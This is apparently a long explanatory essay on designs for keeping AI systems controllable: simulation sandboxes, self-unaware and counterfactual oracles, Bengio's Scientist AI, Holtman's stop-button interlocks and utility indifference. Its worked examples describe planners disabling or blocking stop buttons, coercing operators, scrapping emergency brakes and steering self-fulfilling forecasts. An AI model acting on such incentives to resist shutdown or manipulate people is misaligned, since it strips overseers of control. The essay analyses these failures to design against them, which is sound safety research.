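Jake Cannell, in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022), proposes a much larger domain. He would raise AI agents in a simulated world, a "simbox", where they learn, cooperate and compete without realizing that the world is a program. They would probably lack even the concepts needed to suspect it. Their models can include everything in that world, including each other, but not the computers that run the agents or the people watching them. The agents can still plan to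 take over the simulated world.

The simulation produces evidence about the agents' design. Human judges, who can read the agents' thoughts, score how well each agent serves the others' aims, and the builders develop the designs that do well. In one final test, an agent that has gained great magical powers must choose between dying to bring everyone else back to life and ruling the world alone. The judges' scores don't go back into the simulation, so an agent can't learn to please the judges. But builders who keep the best-scoring designs over many rounds are still selecting for high scores, and some designs might score well for reasons other than kindness.

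Cannell estimated that a cluster of 1,000 high-end graphics chips could run 100 to 1,000 such agents at normal human speed if they shared most of their memories and skills. But agents that share too much become copies of each other, so fewer kinds of mind get tested.

In *Blog post review* (2022), Bayesian Investor took the proposal seriously and admitted to having undervalued tests in simulation. The review says a simbox should give the agents little chance of detecting the simulation and little evidence about what kind of world runs it. *distinguishing test from training* argues that this gets very hard with a superintelligence. Its builders could in principle catch every test it makes of its surroundings and fake the results, for example by giving it false memories of having found enormous computing power there, but it would still have ways to defend itself.

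The two sides are partly discussing different systems. Cannell wants to test agents at around human level, perhaps slightly above it in some respects, and an agent like that which has never heard of computers is easier to fool than a superintelligence. The objection matters more if builders want to use the results to predict how a much more capable version will behave. It would be risky to assume that an agent that was kind in a simulated village would still be kind once it was much more capable.

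Simboxes also conflict with how developers train their leading systems, which learn from huge amounts of ordinary text full of references to computers, software and AI. A simbox would need new training material with its own history and books. Supporters answer that a system that is hard to contain because of what it has read is also hard to test safely, so developers should change the training. That is a good reason to want simboxes, but it doesn't make developers more likely to give up ordinary text.

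An agent that leaves the simulation to do real work will also learn about computers, operators and off-switches. It will then have whatever motives its goal produces in a world that contains them. Cannell's method depends on the agent's design having made it care about others by then, so withholding this knowledge protects the test but not the people who later use the agent.

### When the answer leaves the domain

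The drug planner's formula has the opposite problem, since the formula goes out into the world while the planner stays behind. Supporters of this design can argue that any harm would be accidental. A planner with the goal of harming patients could look for a molecule that passes every trial and does its damage ten years later. A planner with no patients in its model can't aim for that, so ordinary testing has a better chance of catching its mistakes.

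That reply gets weaker as the search gets stronger. Yudkowsky warns that a very hard search ends up at extreme solutions, whose other qualities are extreme too. The molecule that binds its target most tightly might also bind a dozen other proteins. He therefore wants the system to stop at an adequate solution and to prefer ordinary solutions to exotic ones. A chemist could follow this by asking for a molecule that binds well enough and resembles drugs people already take safely.

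The designers can also extend the domain to cover the harm. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a specification for automated medical research could limit how harmful the molecules are allowed to be. They note that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't show whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells. Adding cells to the model is fairly safe, since a model of cells contains no off-switch for the planner to protect. But to plan how to give the drug to a million people, the model would have to include doctors, patients and regulators. It is unclear whether hard tasks can stay inside a narrow domain.

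Yudkowsky suggests putting the wider knowledge in a separate checker. It would answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a solution has effects beyond the next day, and it could be somewhat more powerful than the planner because it never designs anything. He insists that its answers should only raise warnings, and that the planner shouldn't use them to improve its solutions. Suppose a planner proposes 1,000 molecules, of which 10 are safe. The checker passes all 10, but it also wrongly passes 2% of the other 990, or about 20, so two-thirds of the molecules that pass are unsafe. People who respond to each rejection by asking for another molecule are filtering in the same way, so a warning is more useful if it makes them stop and ask why the planner keeps proposing unsafe molecules.

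## World models with no concept of the system itself

A planner confined to one domain can't handle jobs that reach outside it. In 2019 Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposed a world model that covers the whole world, including computers and AI laboratories, except for the idea that one of those computers is running the model. He called a system with such a model a self-unaware oracle, where an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. He presented *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* as preliminary brainstorming and invited criticism, and readers raised many objections.

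### How the self-unaware oracle works

The system learns to predict hidden pieces of a huge body of data, such as everything on the internet. A training program adjusts it until it predicts them well, which requires a model of the world that produced the data. Byrnes suggested that the system could be a much more capable descendant of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, or a program that learns roughly as the human neocortex does.

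Byrnes requires that the model have no special flag for the system itself, its parts or its effects. A standard reinforcement-learning agent fails this condition because its model has a special category for its own actions. If the oracle runs on the supercomputer in Mexico, its model can include news of the project there and even the project's source code, but nothing in the model corresponds to the word "itself". Byrnes argues that no amount of third-person information can produce a first-person perspective, and compares this to Hume's principle that facts about what is never imply what ought to be.

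This system has no concept of someone asking it a question, so people get answers by having a small, ordinary program search the model. To find a cure for cancer, Byrnes would have the program look for the least improbable scenario in which someone, somewhere, cures cancer in the next ten years. The output might describe a university scientist who combines an immune therapy with a blood therapy. The program writes the scenario to disk and stops, and people then try the combination themselves.

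The oracle compares the scenarios that contain a cure and outputs the most probable one according to its model. A planner with the goal of curing cancer would instead predict how readers would react to each text it could print, then print the one most likely to lead to a cure. That text might describe a treatment, or it might be a false report that frightens governments into tripling their research budgets. The oracle's search does not favor the false report, because it never compares the effects of printing different texts.

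Byrnes therefore claims that such a system could not manipulate, deceive, try to preserve itself or have the other drives Omohundro described. The failure he could think of was an answer that leaves out something important, such as a proposed cure that doesn't mention it also kills people, and he would guard against this by asking follow-up questions.

If the oracle keeps reading the news after its first success, it will come across stories about the machine in Mexico that cured cancer, and its model will include predictions of what that machine does. When people then ask for the least improbable cure for Alzheimer's disease, the scenario may begin with scientists in Mexico consulting their oracle. The system can't simulate itself exactly, because each simulation would have to contain another, endlessly, so it has to rely on a rough outside view. If the machine in Mexico is manipulative in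 that rough view, the predicted answer will be manipulative too. Byrnes calls this a bizarrely specific error, though it seems less bizarre given how much writing on the internet portrays AI as manipulative. As a precaution, he would ask for a cure developed by a group with no access to any AI oracle.

One drawback Byrnes admits is that the design rules out reinforcement learning, which many researchers expected to be the way to very capable AI. He doubted that it was necessary, because a predictor could learn from the roughly 100,000 years of video on YouTube and because he believed that the human brain learns mostly by prediction. Reinforcement learning has since become a standard part of training leading language models, so giving it up is a bigger drawback now than it was in 2019.

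An oracle also needs people to act on its answers. Byrnes would accept this for a while and use the oracle to help design a safe agent. People could even get the oracle's help in improving it, if they described a self-unaware oracle in the third person and asked how scientists might build a better one. Byrnes didn't see how to make a self-unaware agent directly, because an agent would start modeling itself and adjusting its behavior to that model.

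### The exchange with critics

One reader commented that a system often predicts the world better if it accounts for its own effects on it. The same reader saw no way to tell in advance whether a system would be self-unaware. The reader thought a descendant of GPT-2 might well develop a model of itself, and that a program that learns like the neocortex sounded like a description of people, who are self-aware.

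Byrnes's third example was Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. He claimed that a hypercomputer using it would never arrive at a model containing the statement that it was a hypercomputer using Solomonoff induction. The reader thought this might be true, but only on a technicality. The method considers only computer programs, and no program can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, so none of its hypotheses can be an exact copy of the method.

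Byrnes answered that self-knowledge doesn't require a system to contain an exact copy of itself. A system could believe that it is some predictor on some hardware and then search the news to find out which one. But that reply undermined his example, because the program that Solomonoff induction selects might contain such a belief. He withdrew the example, noting that the answer was "not so obvious". The reader accepted that a working self-unaware oracle would probably be safe and doubted only that anyone knew how to build one.

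Another reader suggested that the data would have to contain no trace of the system's own influence, and doubted that anyone would manage it. This reader had worked at an advertising company that stripped personal details from its records to meet a European legal standard. The company later found that it could still narrow a record down to about three people.

Byrnes replied that he would leave the data as it was and withhold the system's record of its own decisions. To learn that its decisions affect the world, a system needs a record of the decisions, such as "I wrote a 0 into register X", and a record of what followed, such as the programmers reading the register and changing their plans. The internet is full of records of what followed, but the record of decisions exists only inside the machine. Programmers could label each variable as holding either facts about the world or facts about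 the system's own processing, and software could check that the two never mix. Keeping the system unaware of itself would then be a computer security problem. Byrnes was still trying to understand how to program the separation and whether a strong predictor could work with it.

As an admittedly unrealistic example, he imagined a program that lists a vast number of possible world models, none of which has anything labeled "me". The program checks each one against the data and keeps the best. This has the same problem as Solomonoff induction, because a model without that label could still contain a description of one machine that plays the same role as the label.

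A different criticism was that self-awareness is the wrong thing to look for. On this view, a system is dangerous if it chooses its outputs by their predicted consequences, and adding or deleting the sentence "I am running on this computer" in its memory doesn't change whether it does that. Designers would then mainly need to keep the program that searches the model from comparing the effects of its own answers, which is easier to check than whether a large neural network contains a concept of "me". Byrnes found this reasonable but was still uncertain about what could happen when a system includes itself in its model.

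Systems can also optimize without foresight. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics when mutants that survive by chance multiply, without any bacterium planning it. One reader recalled a program that won a contest by claiming so much memory that its rivals on the same computer ran out, although it had no model of them. Byrnes considered this kind of trial and error much easier to control than a search that looks ahead through real-world causes. The memory example also depends on a program that keeps learning from the results of its moves. An oracle that learns once from fixed data and then only answers questions gets no such feedback.

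In later comments Byrnes was more cautious. He disagreed with people who assumed that systems would be self-unaware by default, and he thought it would be a major advance for AI safety if a system could be shown to stay self-unaware however capable it became. He also expected that a capable system with even a little self-knowledge would gain much more. If it were good at finding patterns, it would notice that its own processing resembles people's thinking, much as physicists noticed that the same law governs planets and apples. He therefore thought the system had to lack a concept of itself from the start.

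### Why training doesn't settle what a predictor becomes

Byrnes hoped that a system that learns only to predict would never learn to use its predictions to change the world. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023), Rubi and Johannes examined whether training produces such a system. They call an oracle consequence-blind if it ignores any connection between its prediction and the world it is predicting. It is consequence-aware if it considers the effects of its prediction when choosing what to predict. It is counterfactual if it predicts a world in which it has no influence, such as one where nobody sees its answer.

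Suppose that many traders trust an oracle's forecasts of whether a share price will rise tomorrow. If nobody sees the forecast, the chance of a rise is 60%. If the published forecast is 50% or more, enough traders buy to raise the chance to 80%. If it is at least 5% but below 50%, enough traders sell to cut the chance to 30%. If it is below 5%, they panic and the price is certain to fall. The oracle's penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a rise as 1 and a fall as 0.

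| Published forecast | Actual chance of a rise | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 0.20 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.16 |
| 30% | 30% | 0.21 |
| 0% | 0% | 0 |

A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if its answer stayed hidden. Here it predicts 60%, which is wrong once people read it. The other three forecasts are self-fulfilling, because publishing them makes them true. A consequence-aware oracle designed only to minimize its penalty publishes 0% and causes a crash, because a certain crash is easier to predict than a normal day of trading. Rubi and Johannes worry about the same incentive on a larger scale, because the most predictable worlds may be ones in which everyone is dead.

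Suppose the oracle learns from past prices. Nobody saw its forecasts on those days, so the chance of a rise was 60% whatever it forecast. The best forecast is therefore 60% for a consequence-blind oracle, a counterfactual one and one that would cause a crash if it could. All three get the same expected penalty, 0.24, so training doesn't favor any of them. Their forecasts differ only after the developers start publishing them.

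The data also don't determine how far ahead the oracle plans. An oracle that maximizes total accuracy over all the questions it will ever answer would steer people towards asking many easy questions, while one that minimizes total error would steer them towards asking nothing. Steering people wouldn't help either oracle during training, so both would look like ordinary forecasters.

There is some reason to expect a more harmless result. An oracle already gets the best score in training by reporting the probability it has estimated. Working out which report would score best after publication takes extra calculation that never improves its score on past data, so Rubi and Johannes think that training may favour the simpler policy. But an oracle that reports honestly and accounts for its own influence still has to choose between 80%, 30% and 0%, and because all three are honest, something other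 than accuracy has to determine its choice.

Self-fulfilling forecasts are also a problem for the self-unaware oracle, which can make them without modeling that it is doing so. If its model includes a machine in Mexico that publishes forecasts, then to predict the price it has to predict what that machine will forecast. If it expects the machine to forecast 80%, it should forecast 80% too, and the same goes for 30%. Rubi and Johannes think this oracle might be safer than a consequence-aware one because it doesn't choose a self-fulfilling forecast to improve its score, but nobody knows which forecast it would give.

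One proposal is to have the oracle predict a world in which a simpler forecaster takes its place. In the share example, a stand-in that always forecasts 50% leads the oracle to answer 80%, and one that always forecasts 40% leads it to answer 30%. Whoever chooses the stand-in therefore chooses the price, so the oracle must not influence that choice.

Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the work on indifference methods, proposed an alternative to training on past data, in which an oracle's answer sometimes stays hidden until the outcome is known. In the share example, the operators could hide the forecast on one random day in a hundred and train the oracle only on those days. The best forecast is then 60%, and an oracle that aims for a good score on the hidden days gains nothing by causing a crash on the other days.

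This kind of training is slow and discards most of the available information. If the operators don't get an answer, they may rephrase the question and ask again, and the second answer then affects the outcome used to train the oracle on the first question. Two laboratories could also each run such an oracle. If one publishes 80%, the right forecast for the other is 80%, even if it assumes that its own answer stays hidden, and vice versa. The pair can therefore settle on a self-fulfilling forecast that neither would make alone. To avoid this, each oracle would have to predict a world in which nobody can build any oracle, and Rubi and Johannes don't know how to train one to do that.

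They would prefer an oracle that doesn't realize it exists, citing Byrnes's argument for it, but they say an oracle blind to all its own influence is unlikely to arise by default. Removing the self-concept after training would take very good tools for reading neural networks. Keeping it out would mean censoring the training data, and the system might still work out the missing part from something as simple as the fact that machines can make predictions.

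### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and others, proposes a system called Scientist AI. The paper argues that an agent needs intelligence, ways to act on the world, and goals to be dangerous. Scientist AI is meant to be very intelligent but to have no goals and hardly any ways to act. Its world model proposes theories about the causes of what people have observed, and its inference machine uses these theories to estimate the probability that an answer Y to a question X is correct.

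Scientist AI has "no built-in situational awareness" and no memory that carries over between questions. Bengio and his co-authors argue that pursuing a goal requires a lasting state, because a system has to keep track of the goal. Each question also has a single correct probability, given the theories and the data, so an ideal Scientist AI couldn't choose an answer for its effects. In practice the neural network only approximates this probability, and the researchers treat the resulting errors as an important part of the research.

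A system without built-in situational awareness could still gain it from outside. A user could repeatedly ask the system what an agent would do to reach some goal, carry out the answers, and report the results back to it. Bengio and his co-authors acknowledge that this would turn the system into an agent and could give it situational awareness.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* calls it philosophically difficult to want an AI that can predict the world but can't model itself. The system changes the world by using staff and electricity and by influencing people who act on its forecasts, so a predictor that leaves itself out is predicting a slightly different world. The critique also predicts that Scientist AI would have the same alignment failures as agents.

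Bengio's research organisation, LawZero, published a version that answers the first of these objections by including the system's effects in the model. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor that has to forecast what would happen if someone released a given prediction. In the share example, the operators would ask it for the chance of a rise if they published 60%, and it should answer 80%. It should also answer 80% if they published 80%, 30% if they published 30%, and 0% if they published 0%.

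A separate piece of ordinary code, the scaffold, chooses which forecast to publish, rather than the predictor. It looks for forecasts that stay true after release, which here are 80%, 30% and 0%, and picks one by explicit rules. For example, it could pick the one with the lowest predicted harm and so avoid the crash. If no forecast stays true after release, it can pick the one that comes closest. The choice that Rubi and Johannes worried about still has to be made, but the rules for making it are now in code that people can read and audit.

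The 2026 design excludes any training signal that depends on the machine's influence, a property Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance. It does not hide that influence from the model in the way Byrnes wanted. The predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and its developers may not reward it, or choose between versions of it, according to what happens after they release its predictions. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer in Brazil's World Cup team who predicts that Brazil will lose and then plays badly to make the prediction come true. Training on a fixed set of past matches never rewards this, because a forecast can't change a match that is already over.

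Past text could still teach the predictor to act like a person with something at stake. Much of the internet consists of people trying to persuade or deceive others or protect themselves, and a system that learns to continue their sentences learns these habits too. LawZero therefore plans to rewrite the training data so that most sentences become records of who said what. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives the example of an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would learn to repeat the claim, while the paper's predictor would learn more about the people who make it and separately assign a probability to the claim being true. Similarly, a sentence like "I don't want anyone to switch me off" would enter the data as something that a certain person or program once wrote, and the predictor would have no reason to say it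 on its own behalf.

### How much the new training rules out

Bengio and colleagues test consequence invariance on a small example. A number moves one step left or right at a time, and the published forecast of a step to the right affects how likely that step is. Any forecast between 25% and 75% turns out to be accurate. A predictor that treats left and right symmetrically can't steer the number to +5 from every starting point, because any push it gives on one side has a mirror image on the other. But it can steer the number to 0, since pushing left from the right side and right from the left side is symmetrical. Bengio and colleagues say that consequence invariance therefore prevents some kinds of steering and permits others, and that it is hard to check from a system's answers whether its training met the requirement.

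The main result is that the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialized predictors with about the same training score, and C is the most by which training multiplies that share. For example, if R is one in a million and C is 100, the probability is at most one in 10,000.

The strength of the result depends on two numbers, R and C. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a serious harm would take many wrong answers that fit together, which random initialization would almost never produce. They argue that C is small because training never rewards the harm. They measured neither number, and C is the more doubtful of the two. Training selects strongly for capable predictors, and if some part of being capable also makes a predictor more likely to steer, C could be large even though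 nobody rewarded steering. They acknowledge that such accidental correlations are possible, but their theorem assumes that the correlations stay small.

As long as the predictor's answers about its own influence are accurate, asking about each possible release separately closes the gap that Rubi and Johannes found, because the predictor isn't choosing between releases. But the past data contain no day on which this predictor moved a market, so it has to learn from other cases, such as analysts whose forecasts moved prices, and from small artificial tests that the developers set up and add to the data. Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring accurate answers to such hypothetical questions remains an open problem.

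The protection also covers only one round of training at a time. Events that follow a prediction may enter the next version's training data as ordinary records. Bengio and colleagues reply that a predictor is not rewarded in its current training for influencing future data. But developers also decide which systems to keep. One reader of Byrnes's post described how this could favour bias without any planning. If oracle projects that happen to flatter their owners survive longer, most of the surviving projects will flatter their owners after some years. A company that forbids its engineers to select versions by their effects may still drop a version that its customers dislike.

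Before the scaffold releases an answer, it also uses the predictor to estimate how likely a harm listed by the designers is with and without the release. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps work and a 30% chance that saying so leads to harm, so the scaffold withholds the answer. If the risk without an answer were 1%, releasing it would multiply the odds of harm by about 42. A self-unaware oracle couldn't make this check in this form, because its model leaves out the effects of its own answers.

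The guarantee doesn't extend to agents that other people build around the predictor. Fornasiere and colleagues think that a public version could be safe if users could ask only for facts, not what an agent would do in their position. That would prevent the simplest way of turning the predictor into an agent. But the developers could still build agents with the unrestricted version, and agents are useful. One of Byrnes's critics expected that once a powerful enough model of the world existed, someone would very soon build an agent on top of it.

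## Planning as if the stop button did nothing

Unlike an oracle, which leaves people to act on its answers, a factory machine has to act for itself, so its planner needs a model of what its actions lead to. Holtman's planner has such a model, in which the stop button exists but pressing it does nothing.

### The learning world and the planning world

Holtman uses two diagrams to describe an agent. The learning world is the environment in which the agent acts. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and a function S, which nobody has to know, sets the probability of each possible next state. The agent records each state, the action it took and the state that followed. A learning program uses this record to build a predictor, L, which estimates the probabilities that S sets. Learning counts as reasonable if L is close enough to S by a test that suits the application,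 such as a minimum score on a benchmark.

At every step, the agent's computer builds a new planning world, which is a projection from the current state. The computer uses L to predict what follows and scores each predicted step with R, a reward function the designers supply. It then finds the policy (a rule that gives an action for each state) that earns the most expected reward in the planning world. The agent takes that policy's action in the learning world, adds the result to its record, and repeats the process from the new state.

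An ordinary agent of this kind has a planning world that is as accurate as L allows. The designers of a counterfactual planner make its planning world inaccurate on purpose. The simplest example looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, although the agent keeps running after that. In the ten-step factory job, a planner that looked three steps ahead would score working at 3 and disabling the switch at 2, because the shutdown comes after step 3, outside its planning world. Such a planner also never starts a project that needs more than three steps to become worthwhile, so its overseers have less to watch for.

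### Three ways to stop the agent

The design that deals with off-switches is the safety-interlock agent. An interlock is a mechanism that stops a machine under certain conditions. The agent has a mode, which starts as "go" and changes permanently to "stop" as soon as one of these conditions holds:

- Stop button: someone has pressed the button.
- Time limit: the agent has run for more than a set number of steps. This covers the case where the overseers can no longer act.
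- Power limit: the expected total reward of the best policy in the planning world exceeds a set maximum.

In go mode, the agent takes the action that is best in the planning world. In stop mode, it does nothing from then on, though a more advanced version could run a prepared shutdown routine.

The power limit guards against the possibility that an agent's abilities might grow too fast for anyone to reach the button in time. Holtman follows the philosopher Bertrand Russell in defining power as the ability to achieve goals, whether through intelligence, money or anything else, and measures it by the expected reward in the planning world. Suppose the factory's designers set the limit at 10.5 units. Ordinary work is worth 10, so the machine starts normally. If the planner finds a plan worth 11 that involves stripping the switch's cable for copper, the interlock stops the machine before it touches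 the cable. The interlock would also stop the machine if the planner found a harmless plan worth 11, so somebody would have to check each alarm and decide whether to raise the limit.

The mode exists only in the learning world. The planning world contains the button and the operator, and L may correctly predict that the operator will press the button after step 3. But in the planning world the press doesn't stop the agent from acting, so preventing it wastes a step. The designers don't have to change the planning world to get this result. They use the one an agent without interlocks would have, and it becomes inaccurate because they have added interlocks to the real machine.

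The designers write the part of the planning world that determines whether the agent can act, and L predicts only how the environment responds. The designers therefore don't have to find and delete the fact "the operators can turn this machine off" from a learned model. That would be difficult, because a large model might represent the fact in several places or learn it again.

### Knowing about the button

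Holtman doesn't try to keep the button secret, because he thinks it is hard to stop a reasonably curious agent from eventually learning about its off-switch. A design that relies on secrecy is only as safe as whatever the agent does after finding out. Safety depends instead on whether the agent's plans score better when the button stays unpressed. More accurate knowledge of the button doesn't make them score better in the interlock agent, because its planning world lets it carry on whether or not the button is pressed.

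Inaccurate knowledge can give the planner a reason to guard the stop button. For example, L might wrongly predict that pressing the button would set off explosives in the factory. That mistake is large and unlikely, but a subtler one could come from the agent's own records, which may include earlier runs that ended with a press. After each press, the agent did nothing and the machine stood still. The correct prediction is that the machine stands still when the agent does nothing, but the same records fit equally well with a predictor in which the machine stands still after a press whatever the agent does. With that predictor, the planning world would contain a working off-switch.

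The general form of this mistake is a predictor that ignores the agent's actions and still matches the record perfectly, for example by storing every past step in a giant table. Holtman defends against it with random exploration, which adds unusual combinations of state and action to the record, and with a preference for simple predictors, which counts against the table. But a stopped agent doesn't explore, so random exploration can't help after a button press unless the designers collect such data separately.

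### How the design can still fail

Even with accurate predictions, the planner may have an indirect reason to control the button. Most obviously, its reward function may reward it for keeping people away from the button. A less obvious reason is coercion, such as threatening to kill people unless they help it make more paperclips. The people in the planning world are models of real people, who expect the button to work, so they may try to press it before giving in. If L captures this, blocking the button makes the threat more effective.

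Suppose the factory machine can threaten its operators into handing over materials worth 5 units. If they can reach the button, the threat works 10% of the time, and the plan scores 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 10.5. If the machine first spends a step blocking the button, the threat works 60% of the time, and the plan scores 9 + 0.6 × 5 = 12. The planner therefore blocks the button, even though it predicts that the button will do nothing.

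Holtman wants the overseers to watch for attempts to block the button and to press it before an attempt succeeds. If the planner predicts that the overseers will always press the button in time, it has no reason to try to block it. If it predicts that an attempt will probably succeed, the plan's expected reward may be so high that the power limit stops the agent before its first move. If the limit doesn't stop it, the agent has become unsafe.

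The people in the planning world may also do things that real people wouldn't. In simulations of the related agent with an input terminal for correcting its goal, the modelled people physically attacked the agent because their terminal didn't work in the planning world. The interlock agent could face the same problem. If L predicts that operators will reach for a sledgehammer when the button does nothing, the planner has a reason to defend itself against an attack that real operators, whose button works, would never need to make.

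Three other failures could damage the interlocks themselves. The agent may have an unrelated reason to take them apart, as with the copper cable. L may be wrong about what an action does to them. And an agent that explores by trying random actions may hit the panel. Methods exist for reducing all these risks, but Holtman argues that none can provably reduce them to zero for a machine that works among people. He therefore wants every powerful agent to have several independent safety mechanisms, and he wants policymakers to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. He treats separately the danger that an agent tampers with its own computer or builds a second machine without interlocks.

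Leaving the time limit out of the world model also means that the agent may be halfway through a job when its time runs out, with a furnace open or a load hanging from a crane. A planner that modeled the time limit would have put the load down first.

### Would a smarter agent remove the interlocks?

A common objection is that interlocks reduce the reward an agent can earn, so a sufficiently intelligent agent will remove them. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, illustrates this with a program that searches for ways to make paperclips. Its designers later add a function that shuts it down. If the program can rewrite its own code and correctly models how the shutdown function affects future paperclip production, its search will favour deleting the function.

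Holtman answers that the objection treats two agents as one. Only the agent in the planning world maximizes R, and that world has no interlocks to remove. The agent in the learning world takes the actions that come out of the planning world, and no part of it scores those actions by how much R they earn in a world with interlocks. A more intelligent agent would have a better predictor and a stronger search, but neither would add the interlocks to the planning world. He adds that the learning-world agent can still be described as a maximizer if its reward is 1 whenever it does exactly what its program specifies and 0 otherwise, but it would earn nothing under that reward by removing an interlock.

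This is a good answer for an agent built from these parts. Arbital's argument applies only to a search that correctly models the effect of the shutdown function, and Holtman's search doesn't. The answer doesn't cover the internals of a learned predictor, but it doesn't need to as long as the connection between the button and the agent stays in the part that the designers wrote.

The answer is much weaker for a system that learns its own goals. Developers of today's leading AI systems train one large neural network, and any planning and goals develop inside it, instead of writing a reward function for a separate search program. There may be no separate planning world from which to leave out the interlocks. Holtman notes that developers could in theory train a network with a reward of 1 for doing what a counterfactual planner would do, but he expects the training time to be impractical.

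Even if someone managed to train a network to act like the counterfactual planner, the network might have learned either to imitate that planner or to value factory output, understand its off-switch, and act like the planner because training rewarded that. Both networks would get the same score until a situation came up in which they acted differently. Holtman's argument applies to the counterfactual planner, but we can't tell from it which network the training produced.

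### Paying a planner to accept shutdown

An older approach changes the planner's goal instead of its forecast. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studies a planner that acts once, sees whether its programmers press a shutdown button, then acts again. The paper looks for a way of scoring outcomes that would make the planner shut down when someone presses the button, and give it no reason to prevent or cause the press. The planner should also build other machines only if they obey the button too, and otherwise pursue its normal goal.

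They doubted that penalties were a general solution. A planner with a reason to deceive its programmers and a penalty for deception will look for a way to mislead them that falls outside the definition of deception. They compared the penalty to a cooling element added to a toaster to counteract a heating coil that burns the bread. They wanted a planner with no reason to deceive anyone.

One idea is to reward the planner for shutting down. In the factory, a fixed total of 0 units for being switched off was too low and one of 20 was too high. With a total of c units, working scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3c and disabling the switch scores 9, so the planner leaves the switch alone only if c is more than about 6.7. If it can get its own switch pressed without losing any units, doing so scores c, which is better than working if c is above 10. Soares and colleagues prove a general version, in which the planner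 will give up some of its score to prevent the press if the reward for shutting down is too low, and to cause the press if the reward is too high. They warn that a planner that can't press the button itself might deliberately do harm so that its programmers will.

The range between 6.7 and 10 is fairly wide only because disabling the switch lowers the machine's payoff by a whole unit. If the penalty were a tenth of a unit, the range would start at about 9.7, and with no penalty, only a value of exactly 10 would work. *Absolutist AI* (2023) calls this kind of balancing nearly impossible. It proposes instead an agent that would prefer nobody pressed the button but has strict duties to leave it alone and to obey it. That removes the need for balance, though the agent would still have a motive to find loopholes in its duties.

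The 10 is the score the planner could get if nobody pressed the button. Designers will rarely know this number in advance, so Stuart Armstrong proposed having the planner calculate it, a method called utility indifference. In Arbital's account, the planner's score after a press is the value of its shutdown plus a top-up. The top-up is the best score it could expect from its normal goal minus the best it could expect from shutting down. If a clean shutdown is worth 2 units, the top-up is 8 and the total is 10.

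Working now scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 10, while disabling the switch scores 9 and stripping the cable scores 11. These are the same scores as when the model leaves out the switch. The chance of a press no longer affects the scores, so the planner acts as if nobody will ever press the button, even though it may predict the press correctly.

Holtman found the same equivalence in his own work on the input terminal. An ordinary planner that can either make 10 paperclips or use the terminal to enter a new reward function, one that gives an astronomically large reward at every step, will choose the terminal. It would fight its operators for control of it even with a 1% chance of winning. Holtman first solved this by adding a balancing term to the planner's reward. He later got the same behaviour by changing the planning world so that the current reward function also scores all later steps. The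 planner still predicts that people may enter a new function tomorrow, but this doesn't affect today's scores. He prefers the second version because its diagram shows why the planner has no reason to interfere.

By his definition, a planner is indifferent to a variable in its planning world if its expected reward stays the same however that variable behaves. The planner is indifferent to the terminal's signal in this sense, but not to its scrap metal. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) raises the same problem for a simple form of utility indifference. If the agent can use the parts of its shutdown button, even a slight benefit is enough to make it prefer a plan that leaves it without a button.

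### The neglected brake

A planner that acts as if nobody will press the button has no reason to prepare for a press. Suppose the factory machine has a brake needed only for an emergency stop, and the metal in the brake is worth half a unit. Without the brake, a shutdown would fling heavy parts across the hall, which the designers score at −100. Under Armstrong's rule the planner scraps the brake. The best normal score is now 10.5 and the best shutdown score is −100. The top-up covers the gap between the two, so it grows to 110.5, and the total after a press is still 10.5 however bad the shutdown is.

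Arbital credits Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein with this objection, and adds that, for the same reason, a planner able to rewrite itself wouldn't keep its shutdown function. Fixing the top-up in advance would keep it from growing, but the planner would then disapprove of its later self, which would be using a different top-up. Holtman's interlock agent would scrap the brake too, because in its planning world the machine never stops.

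The problem with the brake also arises, on a larger scale, with other machines. If the planner builds a helper, giving it an off-switch takes resources and brings the planner no reward. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), an earlier paper by Holtman, notes that the 2015 designs provably fail the requirement about other machines. *Human Control* (2023) sets out conditions under which utility indifference does keep an agent under control. The agent's indifference must be enough to keep its human supervisor watchful, and the supervisor must still be able to stop the agent and any helpers, whatever the agent did earlier. The agent must also treat every instruction as possible, and caution must not reduce its utility. An indifferent agent won't try to bring about these conditions, so its designers would have to ensure them.

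The planner would keep the brake if its scoring gave shutdown a fixed weight. It could score every plan as 75% of its normal score in futures where the stop button isn't pressed plus 25% of its shutdown score in futures where it is, however likely a press really is. Keeping the brake then scores 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8, and scrapping it scores about −17.

This rule leads to strange bets. Arbital describes an agent that buys a lottery ticket and commits itself to pressing its own button if, and only if, the ticket loses. The ticket has won in every future without a press, and those futures always count for 75%, so the agent acts as if it had a 75% chance of winning. It could try to stop an asteroid in the same way, by arranging a press if the asteroid hits the Earth. The agent would score this plan as if it made an impact less likely, although it doesn't.

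Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered using the agent's true estimate of the chance of a press instead of a fixed 25%. But the planner can change that chance by tying the button to the asteroid. If the asteroid is 99% likely to hit and a press is 10% likely, the planner ties the press to a hit. The press is then 99% likely, so the planner prefers to tie it to a miss, which makes it 1% likely, and the calculation never settles. Olah and Taylor's full proposal has the planner treat the press as independent of its causes, so that tying it to the asteroid gains nothing. According to Arbital, this would probably cause other errors, because the planner could no longer learn from real connections between the button and everything else.

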